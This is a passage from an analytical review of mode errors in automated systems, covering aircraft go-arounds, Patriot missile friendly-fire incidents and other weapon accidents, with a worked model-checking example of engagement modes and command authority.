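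They used the boundaries of these regions to divide each mode into a few states. This gave them an ordinary state machine, which they could compare with the pilot's display using Degani and Heymann's composite. If the display shows only that the aircraft is landing, it looks the same inside and outside the overlap, so the pilot cannot tell from the mode alone whether a go-around is safe. A real pilot also has an airspeed indicator and an altimeter, but would have to combine their readings and compare them with a boundary that no instrument shows.

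In the 2002 model, the pilot changed the flaps when starting the go-around, as the standard procedure requires. In 2008 Oishi and colleagues allowed the pilot to change the flaps later and to raise the landing gear at different times. The region for a safe go-around became considerably larger, because the aircraft could gain speed before the flaps moved. Some of the danger in the first model therefore came from the procedure and not from the aircraft. Even so, in some situations the aircraft could land safely but not go around safely.

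The new state machine had 111 states. The researchers reduced it and proposed a display that recommends actions to the pilot and crosses out those that would make the aircraft unsafe. They report that the method correctly predicted problems in a commercial flight simulator, but give no details of the tests.

Their guarantee depends on the autopilot making the right correction whenever the aircraft reaches the edge of a safe region. The model also leaves out gusts, although the researchers mention severe wind shear as a reason for going around. A real display would need wider margins than the calculation gives.

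Modelling motion also takes a lot of computation. A coarse calculation took less than an hour, but a finer one could take a day. Bolton and colleagues wrote that hybrid methods could handle at most about half a dozen continuous variables at the time of their review.

### Searching everything or simulating more

A simulation can include far more physics than model checking can, because it follows one flight at a time. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two approaches to study an incident on Tarom flight 381. The early Airbus speed protection, which could make a descending aircraft climb, surprised the pilots.

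They found that such a system is hard to analyse by model checking alone, because its behaviour depends on speed and altitude as well as on modes. Crow and colleagues had managed with six variables, but they already knew which details mattered, whereas a designer looking for an unknown surprise does not.

Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2014) later reported, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation*, that both methods found the surprise from the Tarom flight, and that the simulation found others connected with the same logic. Model checking is exhaustive, but it found less because it searches only what the analyst put into the model.

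The simulation is more realistic than the search but covers only the flights that somebody runs. For a new design, it makes sense to search a coarse model first and then simulate the counterexamples, varying the speeds and the pilot's timing around them. Heitmeyer and colleagues did the first part of this when they replayed the valve fault on the full specification. If the simulation produces a surprise that the search missed, it shows the analyst which detail to add to the model.

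### Automation that learns when to speak up

All these methods require a description of the machine's behaviour before the search begins. Automation that adapts to its user is harder to describe, because its response to the same situation may change over time.

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for piloted air taxis. The system compares positions from GPS, a laser scanner and an inertial sensor, and warns the pilot when the sensor in use seems unreliable, as GPS can be between tall buildings. It never warns about small discrepancies and always does about the most serious ones. In two ranges between these, it learns from the pilot's answers whether to warn.

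The same discrepancy may therefore produce a warning for one pilot and none for another. What the system has learned works like a mode that neither the designers nor the pilot selected. The researchers recognised that the pilot needs to see this mode, so they added a display bar that is red where the system will warn and green where it will not.

They described the automation and the pilot with *contracts*. A contract states what one part of a system may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. The pilot's contract guarantees that the pilot will respond to each warning within a set time. A program checks whether the contracts together imply the requirements for the whole system, without examining each part's inner workings.

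The researchers then let the pilot break the contract by not answering. This violated two requirements. The first requires the pilot to answer. The second allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable alternative was available a moment earlier. In the first step of the two-step counterexample, the sensor in use was unreliable and a reliable one was available. In the second, the system was still using the unreliable sensor because the pilot had neither agreed nor disagreed.

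A check that assumed a responsive pilot would have missed this, and airline pilots' record of monitoring modes gives little support for that assumption. The working system addresses the problem by switching to a reliable sensor itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds, provided the error is within a safety threshold. The researchers do not report repeating the contract check with this rule. The rule also adds an indirect mode transition and treats silence as consent, so a pilot who disagrees with the warning but is busy on the radio may lose the sensor she trusts.

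The contracts cover the exchange of warnings and answers, but not how an answer changes later warnings. The researchers tested the learning separately, using scripted answers in place of a human pilot's. These answers consistently called for a warning above a certain error. A real pilot might reject warnings because she is busy, which would teach the system to stop giving them. Later she might take the lack of warnings to mean that the sensor is reliable.

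An analyst could search for problems of this kind without modelling how the system learns. The system learns whether to warn in each of two ranges for each of three sensors, which makes six yes-or-no choices and 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A model checker could cover everything the system might learn by letting any of these choices change at any moment, much as Rushby's "whoops" rule changes the pilot's belief. This is feasible only because the designers restricted what the system can learn. If a system could develop new kinds of response, the analyst could not list all the behaviours to search.

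## Weapon modes that decide who or what may fire

The methods described so far mostly consider one operator using one machine. But whether a weapon can fire may depend on several settings, and different people may control them. An order that is harmless under one combination of settings can launch a missile under another, and the person giving the order may not know which combination is active.

### Settings that combine

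In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that a high risk of mistakes was acceptable in Safeguard because it was meant for nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are easier to misclassify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance ruled out automatic mode. Crews began using the mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War because semi-automatic mode was too slow against ballistic missiles.

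An engagement mode can apply to a single type of threat. Hawley describes the Patriot batteries of 2003 as being in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The software's classification of a radar track then helps determine whether the crew must approve an engagement. Suppose a crew has selected automatic mode for missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft. If the software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, the system can fire at it without the crew's approval.

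Launchers also have their own setting, and can fire when ready but not on standby. The table shows how the two settings combine when the software has classified a track as a hostile ballistic missile.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Launch only if the crew authorises it |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch until a launcher becomes ready |
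| Automatic | Ready | Launch unless somebody stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to bring the launchers to ready therefore only prepares them to fire, but in automatic mode it can cause an immediate launch.

Different people control different parts of the configuration. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) describes a control station where one officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several stations, and Hawley writes that an Air Force authority above the battalion approves engagements. Each person can know their own part of the configuration and be wrong about someone else's.

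Permission to fire is also a setting, though an order controls it rather than a switch. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were "weapons free", so a battalion could launch without higher approval. After Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. But a battery in automatic mode with ready launchers can fire without permission, so such an order works only if someone also changes the battery's settings to match.

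### "Bring your launchers to ready"

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In response, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look at each target before anything fired.

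On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala when Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. According to Riggs, a television reporter who had been with the unit earlier in the war, the missile seemed on Echo battery's screens to be heading for the battery itself. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the system already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been. It found one of the F/A-18s instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

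On this account the order was a mode error. In semi-automatic mode it would only have prepared the launchers. Hawley believes the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what ready launchers would do in that mode. The launch was an unintended side effect, one of the features on Leveson's list.

The standby procedure was a reasonable precaution, but it made this error easier to commit. Under it, a change in the launchers' status could make them fire, and an officer at headquarters could order that change. The procedure also hid the automatic mode, which had no effect on the launchers until someone gave an order that sounded like preparation.

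US Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) shows that the summary differs from Hawley's account on the most important point.

| Question | Central Command's summary, in the Washington Post | Riggs | Hawley, in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did headquarters order? | The launch of two missiles | Echo to bring its launchers up | Launchers to ready |
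| Why did a launcher fire? | Headquarters ordered it to | The order started an automated launch of two missiles | The batteries were in automatic mode |
| What was the "missile" on the screen? | The F/A-18 | The F/A-18 | A false track that radar interference had created |

If headquarters ordered a launch, there was no mode confusion, and White died because several people mistook his aircraft for a missile. There are good reasons to prefer Hawley's version of the order. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains that in 2004 he and his colleagues read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people at the Army's air defence centre. Riggs's unnamed sources had described the same order to the launchers 13 years before Hawley published his account, and compared it to cocking a gun. Hawley calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", so a short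 public summary could easily have described it as an order to launch.

The director's intention is less certain. Hawley doesn't explain how he knows it, and Riggs doesn't report that the launch surprised anyone at headquarters. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

The accounts of the false missile are also hard to reconcile. In 2007 Hawley agreed with Central Command that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he wrote that the track did not correspond to any real object. These faults would need different repairs, though both are failures of identification that came before the order.

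Bringing the launchers to ready would not have caused them to fire without the identification failure. Since before the invasion, Patriot screens had been showing missiles that did not exist. Riggs and his crew, in a command post in Kuwait, had nearly fired at another F/A-18 when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. Misidentification can also lead to the shooting down of a friendly aircraft when no engagement mode is known to have played a part. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, investigators cited a false belief that the ship's identification equipment and data link were working properly, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

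Training contributed separately. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, in the batteries and at battalion headquarters, and that it encouraged them to trust the system without question. Bertuccelli, then at MIT, recommended finding out how crews understood the system, which is the mental model an analyst would need to apply Rushby's method.

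Semi-automatic mode might have saved White by giving the crew another chance to check, but they might have authorised the launch anyway. According to The Washington Post, operators at two batteries and headquarters became more confident as their reports seemed to confirm one another. A crew could call up data showing whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but according to Riggs, Echo's missiles had launched before anyone could look.

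Crews may have had little time to check a target in any mode. Bertuccelli roughly estimates 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify it, and 20 seconds to prepare a launcher, or 50 to 100 seconds in all. He puts the flight time of one Iraqi missile type at three to four minutes. That leaves time for a check if the crew starts promptly, although the interceptor also needs time to reach its target.

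A second battery, Alpha, did make that check. About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 appeared on its screens as a missile. Riggs reports that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. If the battery had been in automatic mode with its launchers ready, the system would have fired while they waited. Alpha's launchers were probably still on standby, or the battery was in a different mode, but Riggs does not say which.

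The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. The board also held the director to a duty that operators have in automatic mode, even though he may not have known that an engagement had begun. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley still saw similar incidents in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

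### An exercise that the missile crew did not know about

An officer on the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga also gave an order without knowing what it would do to the weapon. On 2 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, the carrier fired two Seasparrow missiles at the Turkish ship Muavenet, killing five people. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* reports that officers in the carrier's combat centre had planned a simulated attack. They woke the missile crew in the middle of the night without telling them it was an exercise.

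| Person | Part in the launch | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical action officer | Gave permission to arm and to fire | Exercise |
| Weapons coordinator | Passed on permission to arm | Exercise |
| Target operator in the combat centre | Relayed orders to the missile crew | Real attack |
| Missile crew | Set the arming switches and pressed the fire button | Real attack |

The order "arm and tune" armed the missiles. The missile crew and the target operator had learned that it was only for real firings, but the tactical action officer and the weapons coordinator did not know this. They thought they were rehearsing, and their order took the launcher from a safe state to one in which it could fire.

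One of the missile crew asked, "Is this the real thing?" The crew's communication circuit connected them to only one person in the combat centre, the target operator, and he said yes without checking. The court of inquiry found failures in briefing, training and terminology, and did not blame the sailor who fired. It concluded that standard terms for live and simulated attacks would probably have prevented the accident.

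That is persuasive, but the officers also needed a way to discover that the launcher was armed. The court recommended new control equipment that would let them veto a firing. To know when to use the veto, they would also need to see the position of the arming switches.

### A practice launch in combat mode

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese corvette docked at a naval base in Kaohsiung launched a Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile while its crew were preparing for an exercise. A petty officer, alone in the operations room, was working through the launch procedure with the setting that separated practice from combat in the wrong position. The missile flew for about two minutes, searched for a target by itself and tore through a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring the other three people on board.

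Console mode was one of several safeguards that should have prevented this.

| Safeguard | What the exercise required | What the crew had done |
|---|---|---|
| Console mode | Training | Left it in combat |
| Connectors that carry the launch order | Two | Fitted four |
| Training devices that block a real launch | One on every connected missile | Had them on only two of the four |
| Supervision | Throughout | Left the petty officer alone for five to seven minutes |

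The ministry of defence, the navy and the court agree on most of this but disagree about who did what. According to the ministry's report, as summarised in Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), the petty officer's supervisor had set the system to combat mode for two missiles and then left. The petty officer gave the order to fire both, and a training device stopped one of them.

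The navy's chief of staff put more of the blame on the petty officer. According to Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident*, he said the petty officer had connected too many missiles and then hit the launch button by accident. The chief of staff also accepted that the orders for the exercise had been ambiguous. The supervisor thought he had to prepare all four missiles, when the plan was to simulate launching one.

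Prosecutors charged the petty officer, the supervisor and the ship's weapons officer. In 2017 the Kaohsiung District Court convicted all three of causing death by negligence. According to the Taipei Times, the court found that the supervisor had asked for four connectors and ordered his subordinates to fit them. He then tested the missile circuits without noticing that the system was in combat mode. The petty officer did not notice either, and pressed the launch button for missile number three.

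Combat mode allowed the button press to launch a missile, but the type of mistake depends on whether he pressed the button deliberately. If he pressed it as a step in the practice procedure, as the court's account suggests, he made a textbook mode error, because the same press would have been right in training mode. If he hit it by accident, as the navy's chief of staff claimed, it was a slip that training mode would have made harmless.

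The accounts also leave unclear how the console came to be in combat mode. The ministry reported that the supervisor set the mode, but also faulted him for not checking it. He may have needed combat mode for the circuit test and forgotten to switch back. That would fit both the ministry's and the court's findings, but neither offers this explanation.

The supervisor was sentenced to two years in prison, the petty officer to 18 months and the weapons officer to 14 months. The judge considered the supervisor more negligent than the man who pressed the button, and noted that he had refused to admit any wrongdoing. This division of blame seems fair as far as the mode is concerned, because the supervisor had prepared the configuration that the petty officer inherited.

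The ministry found that training and supervision had failed well beyond the operations room. Officers on the ship did not know their weapon procedures well enough. The commander had been in his post for less than three months, too short a time under navy rules for such an exercise. The crew's mistake did not involve identifying a target, because nobody on the ship was trying to attack anything.

The navy promised to redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches. The training devices suggest that the new safeguards should not depend on what the crew believes. If the ministry's account is right, one of these devices stopped a missile even though nobody had noticed that the console was in combat mode.

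### A new battery and the wrong coordinates

A change of state can also redirect a weapon without affecting who is allowed to fire it. On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force controller on the ground in Afghanistan was directing a B-52 bomber against a Taliban outpost north of Kandahar. He used a portable GPS receiver to work out the outpost's coordinates. When he changed the receiver's battery, it replaced those coordinates with its own position. A 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed on a command post that American soldiers shared with their Afghan allies.

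The AP reports three Americans and five Afghans among the dead. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) reports that Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim leader, was injured.

Loeb's *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002), a Washington Post report that relied on one senior defence official, first made the explanation public. Backspace's *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002) quotes the report and adds that the controller did not realise how the receiver would behave after a battery change. Heitmeyer later used the case in her talk on software requirements and stressed that the receiver had worked as its designers intended.

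Her version differs from the press reports in some details. She describes a soldier who saw a low-battery light, changed the battery and pressed "Fire", and who died with three comrades. The press reports describe a controller who called in a bomber, and say that three Americans died. Dawn also reports that the battery died by itself after the controller had entered the target. These differences don't change the main point, that the receiver restarted with different coordinates from the ones he had entered.

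By Bredereke and Lankenau's test, two states belong to different modes if the difference matters for safety, so this was a mode error and not just a data error. The receiver showed a position throughout, but the change from the target's position to the controller's own determined where the bomb fell. Reading the coordinates to a bomber was right only before that change. The controller could see the numbers, but both positions would have appeared as coordinates, and they probably looked similar because the two places were in the same area.

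A model with one variable and one rule would have exposed the problem. The variable records whether the stored coordinates are the target's or the receiver's own, and the rule forbids sending the receiver's own position as a target. A model checker would find that the rule is violated when the controller enters the target, changes the battery and then sends the coordinates. However, the analyst would have to think of including the battery, which is easy to leave out of a model of targeting.

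Better training could have taught the controller to re-enter the target after any restart, and a second person could have compared the coordinates with the command post's position before the bomber released its weapon. The controller knew which position was the enemy's, so he had not misidentified anyone.

A receiver that starts with its own position is sensible for a user who wants to know where he is, but dangerous when those coordinates can be used as a target. A safer receiver would start with the target field blank, much like the "None" mode that Faulk added for the A-7. The controller would then have had to enter the target again before he could send it.

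## A worked check of an automatic engagement mode

The standby-and-ready sequence of 2003 is small enough to check by hand. Patriot's software specifications are not public, so the model below illustrates Hawley's account of the sequence, not the real software. As in Rushby's method, the model runs the machine and a person's belief about it side by side. That person is the commander, an officer at headquarters who decides when the launchers become ready.

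### Six variables and five events

Each variable has two values, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Mode | Semi-automatic or automatic |
| Launcher | Standby or ready |
| Track | None or missile |
| Ordered | Whether the commander has ordered a launch |
| Fired | Whether the system has launched |
| Belief | Whether the commander believes automatic mode is on |

The battery crew sets the mode, and the commander gives the orders.

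| Event | When it can happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | There is no track | A missile track appears |
| Ready | The launcher is on standby | The launcher becomes ready |
| Order | There is a track | Ordered becomes "yes" |
| Change mode | At any time | The mode switches, but the commander's belief does not |
| Fire | There is a track, the launcher is ready, and either automatic mode is on or the commander has ordered a launch | Fired becomes "yes" |

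The model stops at the first launch. Otherwise the crew could change the mode afterwards, and the check would compare the launch with the wrong mode.

The search starts with the system in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, as the batteries were in 2003, and with nothing on the screen. The commander may start with either belief. From these starting states, the system can reach 30 of the 64 combinations, and six of those include a launch.

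### "Fired only if ordered"

An obvious safety rule is that the system never fires without an order:

fired ⇒ ordered

It fails after three events.

| Event | Mode | Launcher | Track | Ordered | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Automatic | Standby | None | No | No |
| Detect | Automatic | Standby | Missile | No | No |
| Ready | Automatic | Ready | Missile | No | No |
| Fire | Automatic | Ready | Missile | **No** | **Yes** |

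This result is expected because the model comes from an account of the same sequence. More usefully, the check shows that two of the six launches break the rule, and they differ only in what the commander believes. In one, she thinks the system is in semi-automatic mode. In the other, she knows it is in automatic mode and makes the launchers ready so that it can defend the battery, which is what the mode is for. The rule therefore forbids automatic mode altogether, because the only way to satisfy it is to require an order in that mode too, which would make the two modes behave identically.

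*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a principle of "non-self-execution", under which the output of an AI model can never directly trigger the use of force. This principle would be hard to follow during an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. Hawley, one of automatic mode's sharpest critics, accepts that such an attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and that it clearly requires a high level of automation.

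A weaker rule allows automatic launches as long as the commander knows the mode:

fired ⇒ ordered, or (automatic mode is on and the commander believes it is on)

Only one of the six launches breaks this rule, the one in which the commander is wrong about the mode. The rule covers only one of Hawley's two explanations for 2003, that the director did not know the mode. If he knew the mode but forgot what ready launchers would do in it, the launch would not break the rule. To catch that error, an analyst would have to record whether the commander expects her order to cause a launch, so the model would have to include what she thinks the ready order does as well as which mode she thinks the system is in.

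### Three repairs

One repair makes the ready order switch the system to semi-automatic. The original sequence then stops before the launch, because firing needs a separate order. A trained commander knows about the switch, so in the model the ready order also sets her belief to "off". Even with this repair, a sequence of four events violates the weaker rule.

| Event | Mode | Launcher | Commander believes automatic is on |
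|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Automatic | Standby | Yes |
| Detect | Automatic | Standby | Yes |
| Ready | Semi-automatic | Ready | No |
| Crew reselects automatic | **Automatic** | Ready | **No** |
| Fire | Automatic | Ready | No |

The crew might reselect automatic for a good reason, such as a missile on the screen. The repair has also made things worse for a commander who starts out knowing that automatic mode is on. She could not break the rule in the original design, but now she can, because she trusts the ready order to have turned automatic mode off.

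Locking the mode once the launchers are ready would prevent this. It would also make automatic mode useless, since the system could never be in automatic mode with a launcher able to fire.

A second repair is to have the system prompt the commander for confirmation when she orders the launchers to ready in automatic mode. The prompt has to appear even when the screen shows no tracks. Otherwise, she could make the launchers ready before a track appeared, and the system would fire at the next one without ever having prompted her.

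The third repair shows the mode on the commander's display, and she checks it before each order. It fails in the same way as the confirmation. The crew switches to semi-automatic, and the commander orders the launchers to ready. With the confirmation repair she gets no question, and with the display repair she sees "semi-automatic". Both are correct at that moment. The crew then switches back to automatic, a track appears and the system fires.

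| Repair | Mode locked once launchers are ready | Crew can change the mode at any time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| Ready selects semi-automatic | Passes, but automatic mode can never fire | Fails after four events |
| Ready asks for confirmation | Passes if the commander reads the question | Fails after five events |
| Display shows the mode | Passes if the commander looks before ordering | Fails after five events |

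All three repairs guard the ready order, but a launch also becomes possible if someone selects automatic mode when the launchers are already ready. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) treats the power to select a mode as a second level of authority, separate from the powers each mode gives the operator and the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) makes that power asymmetric. A person can hand control to the machine only by mutual agreement, but can take it back alone.

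The same asymmetry works here. Suppose the crew can select semi-automatic mode at any time but needs the commander's agreement to select automatic mode while a launcher is ready. Any of the three repairs then satisfies this weaker rule, and automatic mode remains usable.

This result assumes that the commander does not forget the mode. Rushby's "whoops" rule, which flips a belief at random, could represent a change of shift at which nobody mentions the mode. The new commander does nothing, a track appears, and the system fires without her knowing that it could. A display helps only if she looks at it even when she has no order to give. Of the designs in the table, only the first repair with a locked mode still works if the commander forgets the mode, because it does not depend on what anyone believes.

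An officer may also need more than a glance to read the display. MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004) on the Patriot console label separate areas for console mode, engagement and launcher control. An officer who has to combine readings from different areas can read each one correctly and still not realize that the next order will fire a missile. A single line reading "ready will launch" would be clearer.

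### What confirmation costs

A launcher that never works would satisfy every rule so far. The model therefore also needs a requirement that the system fire in time.

This kind of requirement is harder to check because, as in Rushby's autopilot model, nothing forces events to happen, so the search can always return a sequence in which nobody does anything. Adding a clock solves part of the problem by turning the requirement into an invariant, "the clock never passes 60 seconds with a track present and no launch", but the analyst still has to assume how quickly people answer.

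Suppose the last useful moment to fire comes 60 seconds after the track appears, a launcher takes 20 seconds to prepare, and each confirmation takes 15 seconds. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Design | Seconds before launch | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, launchers already ready | 0 | Yes |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | 20 | Yes |
| One confirmation, then preparation | 15 + 20 = 35 | Yes |
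| Three confirmations in turn, then preparation | 45 + 20 = 65 | No |
| Three confirmations in turn, during preparation | 45 | Yes |

The last design needs a third launcher state, "prepared", in which the launcher has finished preparing but cannot fire. According to Hawley, the director thought he was ordering this state in 2003. An order to prepare would mean the same thing in both modes, which would remove the original confusion as well as save time. Someone would still have to order the launchers enabled later, but that order would not sound like preparation.

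The deadline also detects the case where a commander wrongly believes automatic mode is on and waits for a launch that never comes. The belief rule cannot detect this case because nothing has fired.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to measure the effect of a slow decision when two drones and a ground vehicle defend a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. It models the system as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only when all the tokens it needs are present. One step needs a token for a confirmed threat and another for a supervisor's authorisation, an arrangement set out earlier in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026).

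When the supervisor refused, the system recognised the threat in all 20 runs and never sent a vehicle. The mission went ahead in every run when the authorisation came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the threat was confirmed, and in none when it came after 20 seconds. The camera could keep confirming the intruder for about 8.5 seconds, and each confirmation stayed valid for 10 seconds, so after about 18.5 seconds no valid confirmation remained and an authorisation had no effect. Borghoff and colleagues conclude that designers should base how long confirmations stay valid on the time people need to decide as well as on the sensors.

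Longer lifetimes would not have helped Patriot much. Hawley writes that after the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot, which was often impractical against ballistic missiles because there was too little time. In his view, the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that no more missiles came.

Designers must also decide what happens if the commander does not answer. The air-taxi system of Ganeriwala and colleagues acts by itself after five seconds. If a weapon did the same, requiring confirmation would only delay automatic engagement. If it held fire instead, a broken radio could leave the battery undefended. The model can show the consequences of either choice but not which is worse, because that depends on how often the tracks are real. The deadline rule treats every track as real, although in 2003 missing the deadline would have saved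 the pilot.

### When an order is only practice

In the Taiwanese accident of 2016, the console was in combat mode during what should have been a practice launch. Representing this takes two more variables, the console's actual mode (training or combat) and the mode the operator believes it is in, which raises the number of combinations from 64 to 256. In training mode, "fire" produces only a simulated launch.

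The search quickly finds a sequence in which the console is in combat mode, the operator believes it is in training mode, and he gives the order to fire. This sequence satisfies the rule "fired only if ordered" because he gave the order. The rule, which was too strict for automatic mode, is too weak here, so the analyst has to require that whoever gives the order believes the launch will be live.

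The system could also fire at one track because of an order meant for another. In the model, "ordered" stays "yes" once the commander has given the order, even if the first track disappears and a second takes its place.

Borghoff and colleagues anticipated this by tying each authorisation to one threat and letting it expire after 15 seconds. But a mission did not use up the authorisation, so an early version of the system released a new mission each time the sensors reconfirmed the threat, and assigned that mission to the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, both drones received the same target, converged on it and collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once, a requirement that the published design had not mentioned and that they discovered only by running the system.

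Adding launchers makes the model grow faster than adding modes does. Without its launcher, the original model has 32 combinations. Eight launchers that can each be on standby or ready multiply this by 2⁸ = 256, to 8,192. A launch needs only one ready launcher, so for the rules above the analyst can replace all eight with a single variable, "at least one launcher is ready", and return to 64 combinations. That abstraction would not work for a rule about how many missiles remain or which launcher fires.

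Even the larger model is tiny. Rushby notes that engineers routinely search tens of millions of states when checking hardware and communication protocols. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes a nuclear plant control system design with about 550 million reachable states. Two of its modes were never supposed to be set at the same time, but the model checker found a way to set both.

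### Several people with a say

When there are several commanders, an analyst has to decide whose belief about the mode to check. For example, the battery crew might know that automatic mode is on while headquarters does not, as may have happened in 2003.

| Rule for an automatic launch | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| At least one person knows the mode | Passes |
| The person whose action makes the launch possible knows the mode | Fails |
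| Everyone with authority over the launch knows the mode | Fails |

The first rule is too weak, since the launch that killed Nathan White would have satisfied it. The third is the safest, but one officer missing a message would be enough to violate it. The second seems the best starting point, because it protects people from giving an order whose effect they do not know. It also needs to cover launches that no person's action completes. If a track appears while the launchers are ready in automatic mode, whoever holds engagement authority should know the mode.

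*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) describes how to calculate who holds power over an action at a given moment. A group has "execution authority" if it has a feasible way to bring about the action without anyone outside the group. The group is minimal if no smaller group within it could do the same. A veto is complete only if it blocks every feasible way to bring about the action.

Suppose that there is a track and the launchers are on standby. The commander controls the launchers, and a battery officer must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode. The smallest group that can cause a launch in that mode is the commander and the battery officer. Once the crew has selected automatic, the commander can cause a launch alone. If the launchers were already ready, the crew could cause a launch alone by selecting automatic. An analyst could calculate the smallest group for every reachable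 state and flag each event that lets fewer people cause a launch, because everyone concerned needs to know about those changes.

Another approach is to require several approvals in every mode. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes "conjunctive" engagement classes, in which force needs a separate permission from each designated officer's legal check, so one compromised component cannot authorise force on its own. However, one missing permission can block a necessary launch, and if officers answer in turn, their delays add up, as in the 65-second example.

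The belief variable is a simplification, since a commander's belief can be right by luck. Epistemic logic, a formal language for reasoning about what people know, has a stricter test. She *knows* that automatic mode is on only if it is on in every possible state that fits what she has observed. In the original model she sees the track and gives the orders but never sees the mode, so she never knows it, even when she guesses correctly. Every automatic launch without an order therefore fails the test.

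*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) applied this logic to the Therac-25 radiation machine and proposed criteria for when an operator knows enough. The analyst needs to know only what the operator can observe and doesn't have to guess what she believes. However, *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* found little work that uses such logics to describe human behaviour in general, and few tools that combine knowledge with time. For a model this small, an analyst could add the display as a variable and compare the states by hand.

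### From a model to real software

Published work on uncrewed systems comes close to this kind of check but usually leaves out the operator's belief. Borghoff and colleagues show that nothing happens before a supervisor authorises it, but they do not model whether she understands what she is authorising. They say their simulation alone is not enough to test real deliberation and the human interface. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) includes the operator in the verified model, but for civilian air taxis.

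Secrecy makes the gap harder to close because an outsider can check only Hawley's description of Patriot, not the system itself. The real system may have a lock or a warning that he does not mention, or a transition that no public account has described. People with access to the specification could replace the five events with the real ones and use the same method.

They would also have to turn the rules of engagement into formulas, which is difficult. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses an attempt to do this for the civilian Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. Some passages had several possible readings, and formalising all of them was impractical, so the researchers checked only part of the document. Rules of engagement have the same problem, because words such as "hostile" can be read in several ways. Checking who can cause a launch in each mode is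 easier, because it does not require defining such words.

A correct specification doesn't guarantee that the software follows it. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in two widely used open-source drone autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot. One agent proposed flaws, another wrote simulator tests for them, and a third read the logs. The agents reported 147 candidates. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws.

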